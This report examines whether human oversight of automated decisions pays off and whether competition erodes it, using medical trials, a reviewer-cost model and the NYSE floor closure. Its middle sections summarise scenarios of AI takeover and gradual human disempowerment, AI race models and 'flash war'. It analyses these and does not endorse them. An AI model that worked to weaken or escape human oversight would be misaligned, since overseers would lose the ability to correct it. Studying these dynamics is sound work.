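# Where Human Judgment Has Beaten Full Automation, and What That Says About Competition and Oversight

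## What counts as a human in the loop, and what counts as paying off?

Human oversight of automation means keeping people involved in decisions that a machine could make without them. Stock exchanges, hospitals, armies, employers and power stations have automated work that people once did, but many still involve a person, such as a trader who can switch off an algorithm, a radiologist who reads a scan alongside the software, or an officer who must approve a missile launch. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, treats effective human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

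People are also slow and expensive, so many writers hold that competition must, or usually will, remove effective human oversight. This report calls this the erosion claim. Several industries have been automated long enough to test it, but a test requires agreement on what the person actually does and what would count as a gain.

### In the loop, on the loop, full automation

A partly self-driving car can illustrate all the usual terms. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes one that will not change lanes until the driver confirms. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, meaning that the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts or approves. The same car chooses its own route and turns off to avoid traffic, while the driver watches and can cancel the detour. The driver is on the loop for routing, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person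 watches and can stop it. If a child runs into the road, the car brakes before any driver could object. This is full automation, meaning that the system decides and acts with no person approving or watching individual decisions. The driver may have set the sensitivity of the brakes in advance, which Baum and Laux count as an "anticipatory" form of control, but nobody supervises the decision to brake.

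Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two arrangements can look almost identical on paper, but you can tell them apart by asking what happens if the person falls asleep. A system that waits for approval stops, while one that gives the person thirty seconds to object goes ahead.

The labels have long been used in the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that need a human command to fire (in the loop), those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that fire with no human involvement (out of the loop). It also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, points out that people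 who use these phrases often fail to specify which loop they mean. The car's driver, for example, is in the loop, on the loop and out of it within the same minute, so the label applies to a particular decision rather than to the whole machine.

### Adding something and checking something

A person's purpose in the loop cannot be inferred from their position in it. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* gives a typical definition, in which humans "may provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions". Mitchell and colleagues trace this mixture of purposes to separate traditions: in aviation the human prevents harm, in the weapons debate the human authorises force, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback from which a model learns.

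This section distinguishes two of these jobs, contribution and oversight. A person contributes when their work makes the output better, for example by adding information that the machine lacks. A person oversees when they check the machine and have the power to correct, refuse or stop it. A shopkeeper who uses software to order ice cream could do either. She contributes if she raises the order because the village fair is on Saturday. She oversees if she notices that the software has ordered 4,000 tubs instead of 40 and cancels the order. In both cases she overrides the software by replacing its recommendation with a different decision, so the two would look the same in a log of overrides.

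Evidence that her knowledge of the fair improves orders does not show that paying her to check orders is worthwhile, because checking takes a different skill. She knows about the fair because she lives in the village, but to catch the order for 4,000 tubs she has to be attentive after three hundred unremarkable orders. And once somebody gives the software the village calendar, the gain from knowing about the fair remains whether or not she can cancel orders.

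Measurement can also hide the value of oversight. Human contributions show up in average results, but much of the value of checking lies in catching rare, serious failures. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has only about a 7% chance of appearing in a study of 750. A trial that finds no average benefit from a human checker therefore provides little evidence about whether the checker prevents disasters.

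Having a human checker also doesn't guarantee that the human checks anything. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) who approve so many prompts that they stop paying attention. In Baum and Laux's terms, someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgment is in the loop but provides no oversight.

One cause of failed checking is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms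 with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The effect looks smaller in the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, though the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Deference alone does not prove bias, since it is often sensible to follow a machine that is usually right.

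### The best-of-either test

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, a program working alone gets 90%, and the doctor using the program gets 88%. Comparing the doctor before and after the purchase shows a gain of eight points, but the doctor using the program is still two points less accurate than the program alone, and the doctor still has to be paid. Only the comparison with the program alone shows whether full automation would have done better, so a study can't answer that question without a machine-only arm (a group of cases that the machine handles by itself).

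The best-of-either test compares the human-machine team with the human or the machine alone, whichever does better. A team that beats both has achieved complementarity. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this "synergy". They use "human augmentation" when the team beats a human working alone, which is easier to achieve.

Suppose a doctor and a program each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients. Both are right about 740 patients and both are wrong about 40. Of the 220 on whom they disagree, the program is right about 160 and the doctor about 60. The doctor makes the final decision, and she keeps her own diagnosis in 100 of these disagreements. Her overrides correct 40 of the program's errors and introduce 60 new ones, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from the program's 900 to 880, a loss of two percentage points.

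*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general rule. If the machine is more accurate than the human, and the team keeps every answer on which both agree, the team passes the test exactly when the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. So the doctor does not have to match the program's accuracy. If she had overruled it only 50 times and been right in 40, the team would have reached 93%. She needs to recognize when the program is likely to be wrong, and her own score of 80% is weak evidence of whether she can.

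Some real results meet this standard and others don't. The hotel and bird figures below come from one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the machine was equally accurate in each. The two medical rows come from Campagner and colleagues, who examined seven clinical studies and found complementarity in three.

| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Team | Passes the test? |
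|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 90% | 88% | No |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | No |
| Classifying bird images (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes |
| Reading knee MRI scans (Campagner and colleagues) | 76% | 80% | 77% | No |
| Diagnosing colorectal lesions on video (Campagner and colleagues) | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes |

The knee scan results closely follow the arithmetic of the worked example. When radiologists kept their own reading over the machine's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. When doctors did the same with the colorectal videos, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

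A trial that doesn't test the program alone can mislead readers into favoring a partnership that is less accurate than the program. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first unaided and then after seeing a program's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But their counts imply that the program was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have done better, on average, by simply copying its answers.

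The meaning of a disappointing trial can change in the same way. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it gained almost nothing from access to a stronger diagnostician. If the trial had reported only the physicians' scores, the model would have looked useless.

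Studies rarely test the machine alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 measurements of people working with generative AI, and only 171 came with a measurement of the AI alone. Comparison with a person working alone is still useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the choice there is between a person with the machine and a person without it.

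A "human-only" baseline can include help from software. In the stock-ordering experiment *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model beat the better of the other two arms by about 10%, but the "human-only" participants already had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm. The result shows that people and a language model did better together than either did with that algorithm, but the experiment didn't measure what an unaided person would have achieved.

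### Better decisions, and who gains from them

Passing the best-of-either test does not mean that keeping the person pays off. A lender's machine might get 90% of loan decisions right, and its human-machine team 92%. Over 1,000 decisions, the person adds 20 correct ones. If each is worth $10 to the lender and the person's time costs $1 a decision, the lender gains $200 but spends $1,000, leaving it $800 worse off. Even a lender that profited from keeping the person would have a competitive advantage only until its rivals could match the gain, perhaps by buying a better machine.

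If every wrong decision also costs a customer $100, the person saves customers $2,000, and everyone together is $1,200 better off. The private payoff (what the organisation that keeps the human gains or loses) is negative, but the social payoff (what everyone affected gains or loses) is positive. Competition pushes the lender to follow the private payoff, so it will want to drop the person unless a court, a regulator or its own customers make it bear the customers' losses.

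Counting only what an organization would spend on checking a system can leave out most of the harm caused by not checking it. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, for embezzlement. The system involved no AI. Its users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, preferring to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

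The benefit an organisation gets from good decisions also depends on its field. A trading firm earns profit, which it measures daily, but much of that profit may come at other traders' expense, so the firm can gain a lot while society gains little. A hospital is responsible for its patients' health, but its income may depend on how many it treats, and a missed diagnosis can take years to come to light. An army is meant to win wars but seldom fights them, so it may go decades without learning whether its operators were useful, and the civilians near a target have no say in its budget. Success therefore means something different in each field, and a trader's profits are poor evidence of whether a missile crew's judgment is useful.

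There is less direct evidence on private payoffs than on accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the estimates in *AutoAnalysis* do not show how collaboration affects an organisation's performance. In banking and finance, productivity gains from AI are evident, but firms still struggle to demonstrate clear value across the enterprise, according to the SME Finance Forum's summary of *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

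### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Randomised trials and natural experiments rank highest as evidence. In a randomised trial, chance decides who works with the machine, so the groups should differ in little else. In a natural experiment, an outside event decides, such as a rule change or a system failure. The usual weakness of trials is that they are artificial. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists saw suggestions from a system that did not exist, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. They might perform better or worse with a real product that seldom errs.

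Randomisation cannot make up for missing comparison groups either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians. Those who received sound AI advice scored 84.9%, and those who received partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. This is good evidence that bad advice does harm, but the trial had no unaided group and no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether involving physicians was worthwhile.

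Comparisons between organisations come next. They involve real staff and real money, often over years, which trials rarely do. But a firm that keeps people in its decisions may also be richer or more cautious, or have easier customers, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

Single incidents come last, although they are what most people remember. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Kahn and colleagues report that it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. This is a serious finding about how drivers stop paying attention, but it doesn't provide a failure rate, because nobody files a report when a car brakes in time. Ten fatal errors would make a system unacceptable if it had made a thousand decisions, but it might be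 safer than any human if it had made a hundred million.

Incident records leave out the driver who grabs the wheel in time to avoid a collision, just as they leave out the car that brakes correctly. When an operator wrongly overrules a machine that was working properly, the mistake may be recorded only as "human error". Incidents can show how a machine and its supervisor fail together, often in more detail than any trial, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often either one prevents harm.

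## Why would competition remove human oversight?

The erosion claim rests on four premises. People are slower than machines and cost more. Some organisation will therefore remove them from its decisions. Its rivals then have to do the same or lose business. Finally, organisations that drop their reviewers bear only part of the harm from the errors those reviewers would have caught, and outsiders bear the rest.

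### Where the argument comes from

The premise about speed is the oldest. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people can lose control of a machine simply because they react too slowly. For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver can respond. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output, as programmed, and the unsold stock bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. Competition plays no part in this example, since the owner would have gone bankrupt even if he had no competitors.

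Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a scenario that he calls speculative. Companies begin by checking their AI's work carefully. After months or years in which nobody needs to correct it, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". Companies and countries that keep the checks then lose to those that don't.

Hendrycks bases this on the theory of natural selection, which applies wherever individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He is writing about AI systems, but firms could meet the same conditions. They differ in how much they oversee their machines, and they tend to keep their habits from year to year. The dispute is over whether firms with less oversight also grow faster. Hendrycks's evidence comes from AI development, where programs with rules that people could inspect, such as the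 1997 chess computer Deep Blue, gave way to deep learning systems that perform better but are harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that a bank without loan reviewers outgrows a bank that has them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to whole societies. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind companies that cede substantial control to AI, for several reasons besides speed. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. And once a job looks likely to be automated, firms and workers stop investing in the skills for it, so the human alternative gets worse before the machine arrives. Kulveit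 and colleagues fear that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people's work.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells a scenario called the "Production Web", in which several governments try to require human oversight. Automated industries leave those countries or stop trading there, and voters blame the politicians for the lost jobs. Executives who try to restore oversight in their own firms put themselves at a decisive disadvantage. This is the most extreme form of the claim that competition erodes oversight, because neither executives nor governments can stop the process, but the scenario is fictional and isn't evidence that this would happen.

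### When a firm keeps a reviewer

None of these accounts says how large the pressure is compared with what a reviewer is worth. Suppose that a machine makes a firm's decisions and a reviewer checks each one before it takes effect. A firm that looks only at its own costs keeps the reviewer if

λqL > c + d

Here q is the amount by which the reviewer reduces the chance of error per decision, L is the loss from an error, and λ (lambda) is the share of that loss that the firm bears. The labour cost of reviewing one decision is c, and the cost of the delay is d. The left side is what the reviewer saves the firm on an average decision, and the right side is what the reviewer costs. Because q is a net figure, it is negative if a reviewer introduces more errors than they remove, as the doctor does in the previous section's worked example. In that case, no firm should pay for the review.

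Suppose a firm that approves business loans has a reviewer who prevents one error per 1,000 decisions (q = 0.001). An error costs $100,000, so the reviewer prevents an average of $100 in losses per decision. The reviewer's time costs $20 per decision and the delay costs $30. If the firm bears the whole loss, it gains $50 per decision by keeping the reviewer. Any one of the three changes in the table would make it more profitable to remove the reviewer.

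| Case | Reviewer's value to the firm | Cost of review | Firm's choice | Effect of removal on everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (λ = 1) | $100 | $50 | Keep | Loss of $50 |
| Others bear most of the harm (λ = 0.3) | $30 | $50 | Remove | Loss of $50 |
| The machine improves (q = 0.0002) | $20 | $50 | Remove | Gain of $30 |
| Faster rivals raise the cost of delay (d = $90) | $100 | $110 | Remove | Depends on who bears the cost of delay |

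If a firm removes its reviewer because the machine has improved, it saves $50 on each decision and lets through $20 worth of errors, so little is lost and the money can go to something more useful. A firm may also remove its reviewer because others bear most of the harm, in which case it saves $20 a decision by imposing a larger loss on them. Someone who knew only that both firms had dismissed their reviewers couldn't tell these cases apart.

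The firm also has to know q, which is hard when errors are rare. If the lender makes 100 decisions a month, there is a 30% chance that its reviewer will prevent no errors in a year. After such a year, a manager might well conclude that the reviewer is useless, as the companies do in Hendrycks's scenario, even though at λ = 1 the reviewer is worth twice what they cost.

### Better machines and worse reviewers

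The value of q depends on both the AI and the worker who checks it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output, where the final answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses it. In that model, q is the chance that the AI makes an error multiplied by the chance that the worker catches it. The lender's q of 0.001 could come from an AI that makes two errors in 1,000 decisions and a worker who catches half of its errors.

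Now suppose q falls to 0.0002. The machine may have become five times more reliable, so it makes 0.4 errors per 1,000 decisions and unreviewed errors cost $40 a decision. Or the machine may be no better than before, while the reviewer, out of practice, catches only a tenth of its errors. The firm removes the reviewer in either case, but in the second, unreviewed errors cost $200 a decision.

Reviewers are likely to get worse. As a system takes over more of the thinking, its reviewer has less first-hand knowledge of the work and catches fewer mistakes, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a slower process. People learn to check work by doing it, usually as juniors, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops producing the experts it will need later. Experienced reviewers also hasten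 their own replacement, because their corrections become training data.

More reliable machines make skill harder to preserve. In a model from Bauer's *The Institutional Window* (2026), professionals learn to handle AI failures by encountering them while fully engaged in the work, so the rarer the failures, the more of the work they must stay engaged in. With illustrative numbers, software developers need to engage with 75% of the work to maintain their skill if the AI fails 30% of the time, and radiologists with 92% if it fails 10% of the time. Few firms would buy a machine and still have staff do nine-tenths of the work.

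Paying reviewers for correct results also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose that careful checking costs the reviewer $20 of effort and that the firm pays only when the result is correct. If checking raises the chance of a correct result by 0.001, the bonus must be $20,000 to justify the effort, and the firm would owe it on almost every decision because the machine is nearly always right. At q = 0.0002, the bonus rises to $100,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that, in general, the cost of sustaining effort this way grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. But this is a problem with one way of paying reviewers, and the paper goes on to look for better ones.

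Firms might replace the human reviewer with a second AI, which would cut labour costs and delay. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, so a firm that uses one to check another may be less safe than it thinks.

### Harm that falls on other people

A firm can rationally use a machine that nobody checks if the firm bears little of the loss when the machine makes mistakes. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, firms verify a task only when checking costs less than they are willing to spend on it, and making firms liable for the damage raises the amount they are willing to spend.

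The share that a firm bears also tends to be smallest for the worst accidents. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 billion, a reviewer who prevents it is worth $1,000 per decision to society. But a company with $20 million in assets can lose no more than $20 million, so its λ is 0.02 and the reviewer is worth only $20 per decision to the company. At that value, a $50 review isn't worth buying.

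Competition can lower λ directly. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this for a different kind of harm. In their model, firms that automate lay off workers, who then have less to spend on the industry's products. Each automated task saves the firm s and destroys ℓ of demand, but in a market of N similar firms, the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where k measures how quickly integration gets harder, but the share that would maximise their combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. The gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist and grows with each new competitor. With the paper's illustrative numbers, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

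In the reviewer rule, this means λ is 1/N, or 0.5 with two firms and 0.1 with ten. But the result doesn't carry over neatly to errors. When a lender's machine wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant bears the harm however many lenders there are. A monopolist might even care less, since its customers can't go elsewhere.

Markets can also push λ up. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts aviation and self-driving cars with social media. When a plane crashes, investigators can usually establish who was at fault and the company pays, so safety is in its interest. Tracing a harm back to a social media feed is much harder.

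Customers could also reward careful firms if they knew which firms were careful. Bauer argues that AI makes careful firms hard to identify, because it gives every firm polished output whether or not a capable person was involved. He cites a study by Galdin and Silbert of an online labour market, where written applications helped predict which workers would complete a job successfully but lost almost all their predictive value once language models arrived.

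Bauer's solution is for the firm to promise damages if its work is wrong. A firm with capable reviewers fails less often, so it expects to pay less than a firm without them, and customers can treat a large promise as evidence of good reviewers. Contract law often limits such promises. Common-law courts, for example, may refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the actual loss, even if the excess only compensates for the difficulty of proving fault. Bauer examines ten combinations of occupation and common-law setting and finds that damages could be large enough for the solution to work in two, British software development and British auditing. These results come from assumed values, not observed contracts, but they show a way for competition to favour the firm that keeps its human reviewers.

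### Speed, and the first firm to leave

At the starting point in the table, no lender gains by dismissing its reviewer, so the second premise of the erosion claim needs an explanation of why any lender would be the first to do so.

One possibility is that a rival lender bears only 30% of its losses, so it drops its reviewer, answers applicants within seconds and takes customers from slower lenders. The slower lenders' cost of delay rises from $30 to $90, and they drop their reviewers too, even though they will pay for all their errors themselves. If customers care enough about speed, a single careless competitor can therefore lead a whole industry to drop human oversight.

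Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and make bad decisions faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quoted the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Since at least the 1980s, navies have had air defences that can fire without waiting for a person, because incoming missiles leave too little time. Scharre expects this narrow use of automation to grow over several decades, possibly until battles move too fast for people to follow, which some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity". His worst case is a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes.

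Scharre says militaries still have choices about how they use the technology, and that human control is probably worth keeping even if AI becomes the better thinker. An officer can act on an order to defend himself without starting a war, but Scharre isn't sure a machine would understand the consequences in the same way.

The cost of delay has two parts, and only one is a loss to society. If loan applicants lose $90 by waiting, the reviewer costs more than they are worth and should be removed. But if applicants lose only $30 and the other $60 is profit that moves to a faster lender, the slow lender loses that $60 while the economy as a whole does not, so removing the reviewer still leaves everyone together $50 worse off. A rule that slowed every lender equally would eliminate the $60 loss, because nobody could gain customers by skipping the review. Stock exchanges have such a rule in the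 circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too fast. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent.

Two formal models apply the same reasoning to companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors that each account for their own full loss from a catastrophe but still deploy too early, because each ignores the equal loss to the other. Under some conditions, the "suicide region", they deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision there, so a larger L wouldn't keep the reviewer in place. Private liability or a shared prize would weaken the incentive to race.

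Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the contest from the effect of shared harm. In the model, three racing laboratories pass through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, ending the contest removes more than 90% of the extra risk that racing creates, even though each laboratory still bears only part of the harm. If it carries a 25% risk, ending the contest removes 69%. Ending the contest removes less of the risk if the problem of shared harm is solved first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk in the first case and 44% in the second. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't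 slow the race. The percentages depend on the numbers Gan chose, and both models concern the pace of a whole technology, not the review of single decisions.

There is a little experimental evidence too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' safety choices depended on their position in the race, what their opponent did and how the first round had gone. These patterns come from exploratory analysis and need confirming. Every version of the experiment included a rival, so it can't show how much more safely people would have acted without one.

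### How hard competition pushes

When λ is 0.3, a lender that keeps its reviewer anyway gives up $20 a decision. If it would otherwise earn $200 a decision, it can afford this indefinitely, and its owners may never notice. If it would otherwise earn $15, it will go out of business unless it can raise its prices. The third premise, that rivals must copy or lose, is therefore much stronger in an industry with thin margins than in one where a few firms earn large profits.

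*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the leading AI companies and states can sustain cooperation more easily because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, and that governments can regulate companies. This is a reasonable answer for a handful of laboratories, but it is less reassuring for a market with thousands of small lenders.

The reply's author expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making in the end, and thinks this would be good if AI reliably serves human interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore much more about whether losing oversight would do harm than about whether it will happen. The author is far more sympathetic to their argument if the AI can't be trusted.

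Other critics question the timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still made costly errors, q could stay high and reviewers would remain worth paying for. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to delay the adoption of advanced AI, possibly by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and predicts much faster adoption. Slower adoption would give governments more time to act, but it wouldn't change the incentives of a firm that already has the machine.

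### "Must erode" and "tends to erode"

The claim that competition erodes human oversight has a strong and a weak version, and the same authors sometimes use both. Kulveit and colleagues write that firms with strict oversight would "likely" be at a disadvantage, but also that those who resist the pressure "will eventually" be displaced. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that replacing human managers with AI will soon seem "inevitable", because refusing brings immediate economic disadvantage.

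One clear exception would refute the claim that competition *must* erode human oversight. It would be an industry where a machine could do the job alone and firms were free to let it, but some kept human reviewers who actually caught errors, and didn't fall behind their competitors by doing so. This would have to last long enough for competitors to have adopted the cheaper, fully automated method. A defender of the claim could reply that the reviewers will go eventually, but no evidence could refute that prediction unless it included a date.

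Several apparent exceptions wouldn't count. If a reviewer approves everything without looking, oversight has eroded even though the job still exists. A person who improves the machine's output but can't stop it isn't providing oversight. And if a law forces every firm to keep a reviewer, the case doesn't show what an unregulated market would have done, though it is evidence against the Production Web, in which such laws collapse.

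The claim that competition tends to erode oversight allows for exceptions, so only a pattern of cases would be evidence against it. For example, firms under heavy competition might keep as many effective reviewers as comparable firms under little competition, or firms that dropped their reviewers might regularly lose money and bring them back. The best evidence for the claim would be firms dropping reviewers soon after a faster or cheaper rival arrived, while the machine's error rate and the reviewers' skill stayed the same. If monopolies drop reviewers just as quickly once a better machine goes on sale, competition is probably not the cause.

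## Have human traders improved on fully automated trading?

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020, after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, but kept its electronic market open. Earlier closures, such as those after the September 11 attacks and during Hurricane Sandy, had halted all trading (Hu and Murphy, 2020, *Vestigial Tails?*). This time, the same shares traded on the same exchange for two months without the people who normally worked on its floor.

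The closure was a natural experiment in whether people are worth keeping, and a demanding one because speed matters a great deal in trading. Every other US stock exchange was already fully electronic, according to the University at Buffalo (2023).

### Who worked on the floor

Floor brokers trade on behalf of clients such as investment funds. A fund that wants to sell 500,000 shares may fear that the price will fall once others see the order, so it lets a broker decide when to sell and how much to reveal. The broker looks for the best price by dealing with other brokers and designated market makers (DMMs). Each DMM must keep trading fair and orderly in its assigned stocks (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020).

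DMMs trade mostly with their own firms' money and mostly by computer. Exchange rules require them to use algorithms to quote prices throughout the day, but their staff can take over when a stock is hard to price. For example, a 2026 document from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, describes a rule that DMMs must open each stock promptly in the morning, but without undue haste if the new price is far from the last one.

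About 80% of the NYSE's volume was electronic before the pandemic. While the trading floor was closed, floor brokers couldn't execute trades, but designated market makers kept working from other locations and investors still decided what to buy and sell. The closure therefore removed the brokers' work and face-to-face contact on the floor, but not all human involvement in the market.

### Spreads and prices without the floor

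NYSE researchers compared the month before the closure with the three and a half weeks after it. The average bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept, widened. But the Congressional Research Service points out that share prices had a record fall in the first period and rebounded in the second, and either could have changed spreads by itself.

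Difference-in-differences addresses this problem. Suppose the average spread on NYSE stocks rises from 4 cents to 9 cents after the closure, while the average on stocks listed on Nasdaq, which has no floor, rises from 4 cents to 8. The Nasdaq stocks went through the same pandemic, so the method attributes 4 cents of the NYSE's 5-cent increase to market conditions and the remaining cent to the closure. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the floor had stayed open.

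*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) applied this method to NYSE stocks and comparable Nasdaq stocks. Without the floor, spreads on the NYSE stocks widened and pricing errors (roughly, temporary gaps between a share's price and its underlying value) grew. The University at Buffalo puts the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%, so a typical error of 10 cents would have become 10.2 to 10.6 cents. The effect is small, but it favours the market with floor traders over the closest thing to a machine-only market that anyone has studied at this scale.

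The NYSE brought people back in stages. *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, from the securities industry association SIFMA, reports that about 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May and some DMMs followed on 17 June. Staggered returns are useful to researchers because any improvement while only the brokers are back can't come from having DMMs on the floor. Brogaard and colleagues used two partial reopenings that differed from each other to investigate why the floor mattered. Their results suggest that meeting in person helps traders pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients get better results by giving a broker some freedom in how to carry out an order.

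In both explanations, the brokers contribute to trading. Neither credits them with oversight, since brokers were not there to catch faulty algorithms.

One weakness of the comparison is that Nasdaq lists more technology firms than the NYSE. Hu and Murphy suggest that many NYSE companies continued to suffer supply chain disruptions that technology firms escaped, which could have widened spreads on NYSE stocks even with the floor open. Looking at the reopenings as well as the closure helps, because there is no reason to expect supply chains to have recovered on the day brokers returned.

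### A better closing auction?

Hu and Murphy studied the same closure and found that the closing auction improved. This auction sets each stock's official price at 4:00 p.m. by matching buy and sell orders at a single price. Funds use this price to value their holdings, and index funds need to trade at it.

At the time, ordinary investors had to submit most NYSE auction orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter, change or cancel discretionary orders ("D-Orders") until ten seconds before the close. The exchange also published running estimates of the closing price and volume, but left D-Orders out of them until 3:55.

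Suppose that at 3:54 the published figures include orders to buy a million shares and sell 400,000. The estimated price is high because there seem to be too few sellers. But a floor broker has a client who wants to sell 600,000 shares, and once that order appears, the estimate drops. Without floor brokers, the client has to submit the order by 3:50, and everyone can see its effect from the start.

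This is close to what happened during the closure. The share of final auction volume that the exchange had already matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%. The average gap between the estimated price at 3:55 and the final price shrank by about 31%. Both changes reversed when the floor brokers came back.

These gains came largely from the exchange's rules on when orders could be submitted. D-Orders fell from about 30% of auction volume to zero, while orders that investors had to submit by 3:50 rose from 50% to 70%. The early estimates would also be less accurate if a computer had the exclusive right to submit late orders, so the result is poor evidence of whether brokers have good judgment.

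In August 2024 the exchange made the estimates more informative without removing anyone. It began to include D-Orders in them from 3:50, a change that Hu and Murphy had suggested. Bazinas (2024), a data scientist at the NYSE, reports in *NYSE Closing Auction* that buy and sell orders then matched up faster and investors submitted more D-Orders early.

It is less clear whether human traders improved the final closing price. During the closure, the gap between the auction price and the last price before it grew by 4.0 basis points relative to Nasdaq, or 4 cents on a $100 share. Only about half of this increase disappeared after the reopening. A larger gap could mean that the auction set worse prices or that it reflected new information. To distinguish between these, Hu and Murphy checked how much of the price change reversed by the next morning, since a price that reverses was probably wrong.

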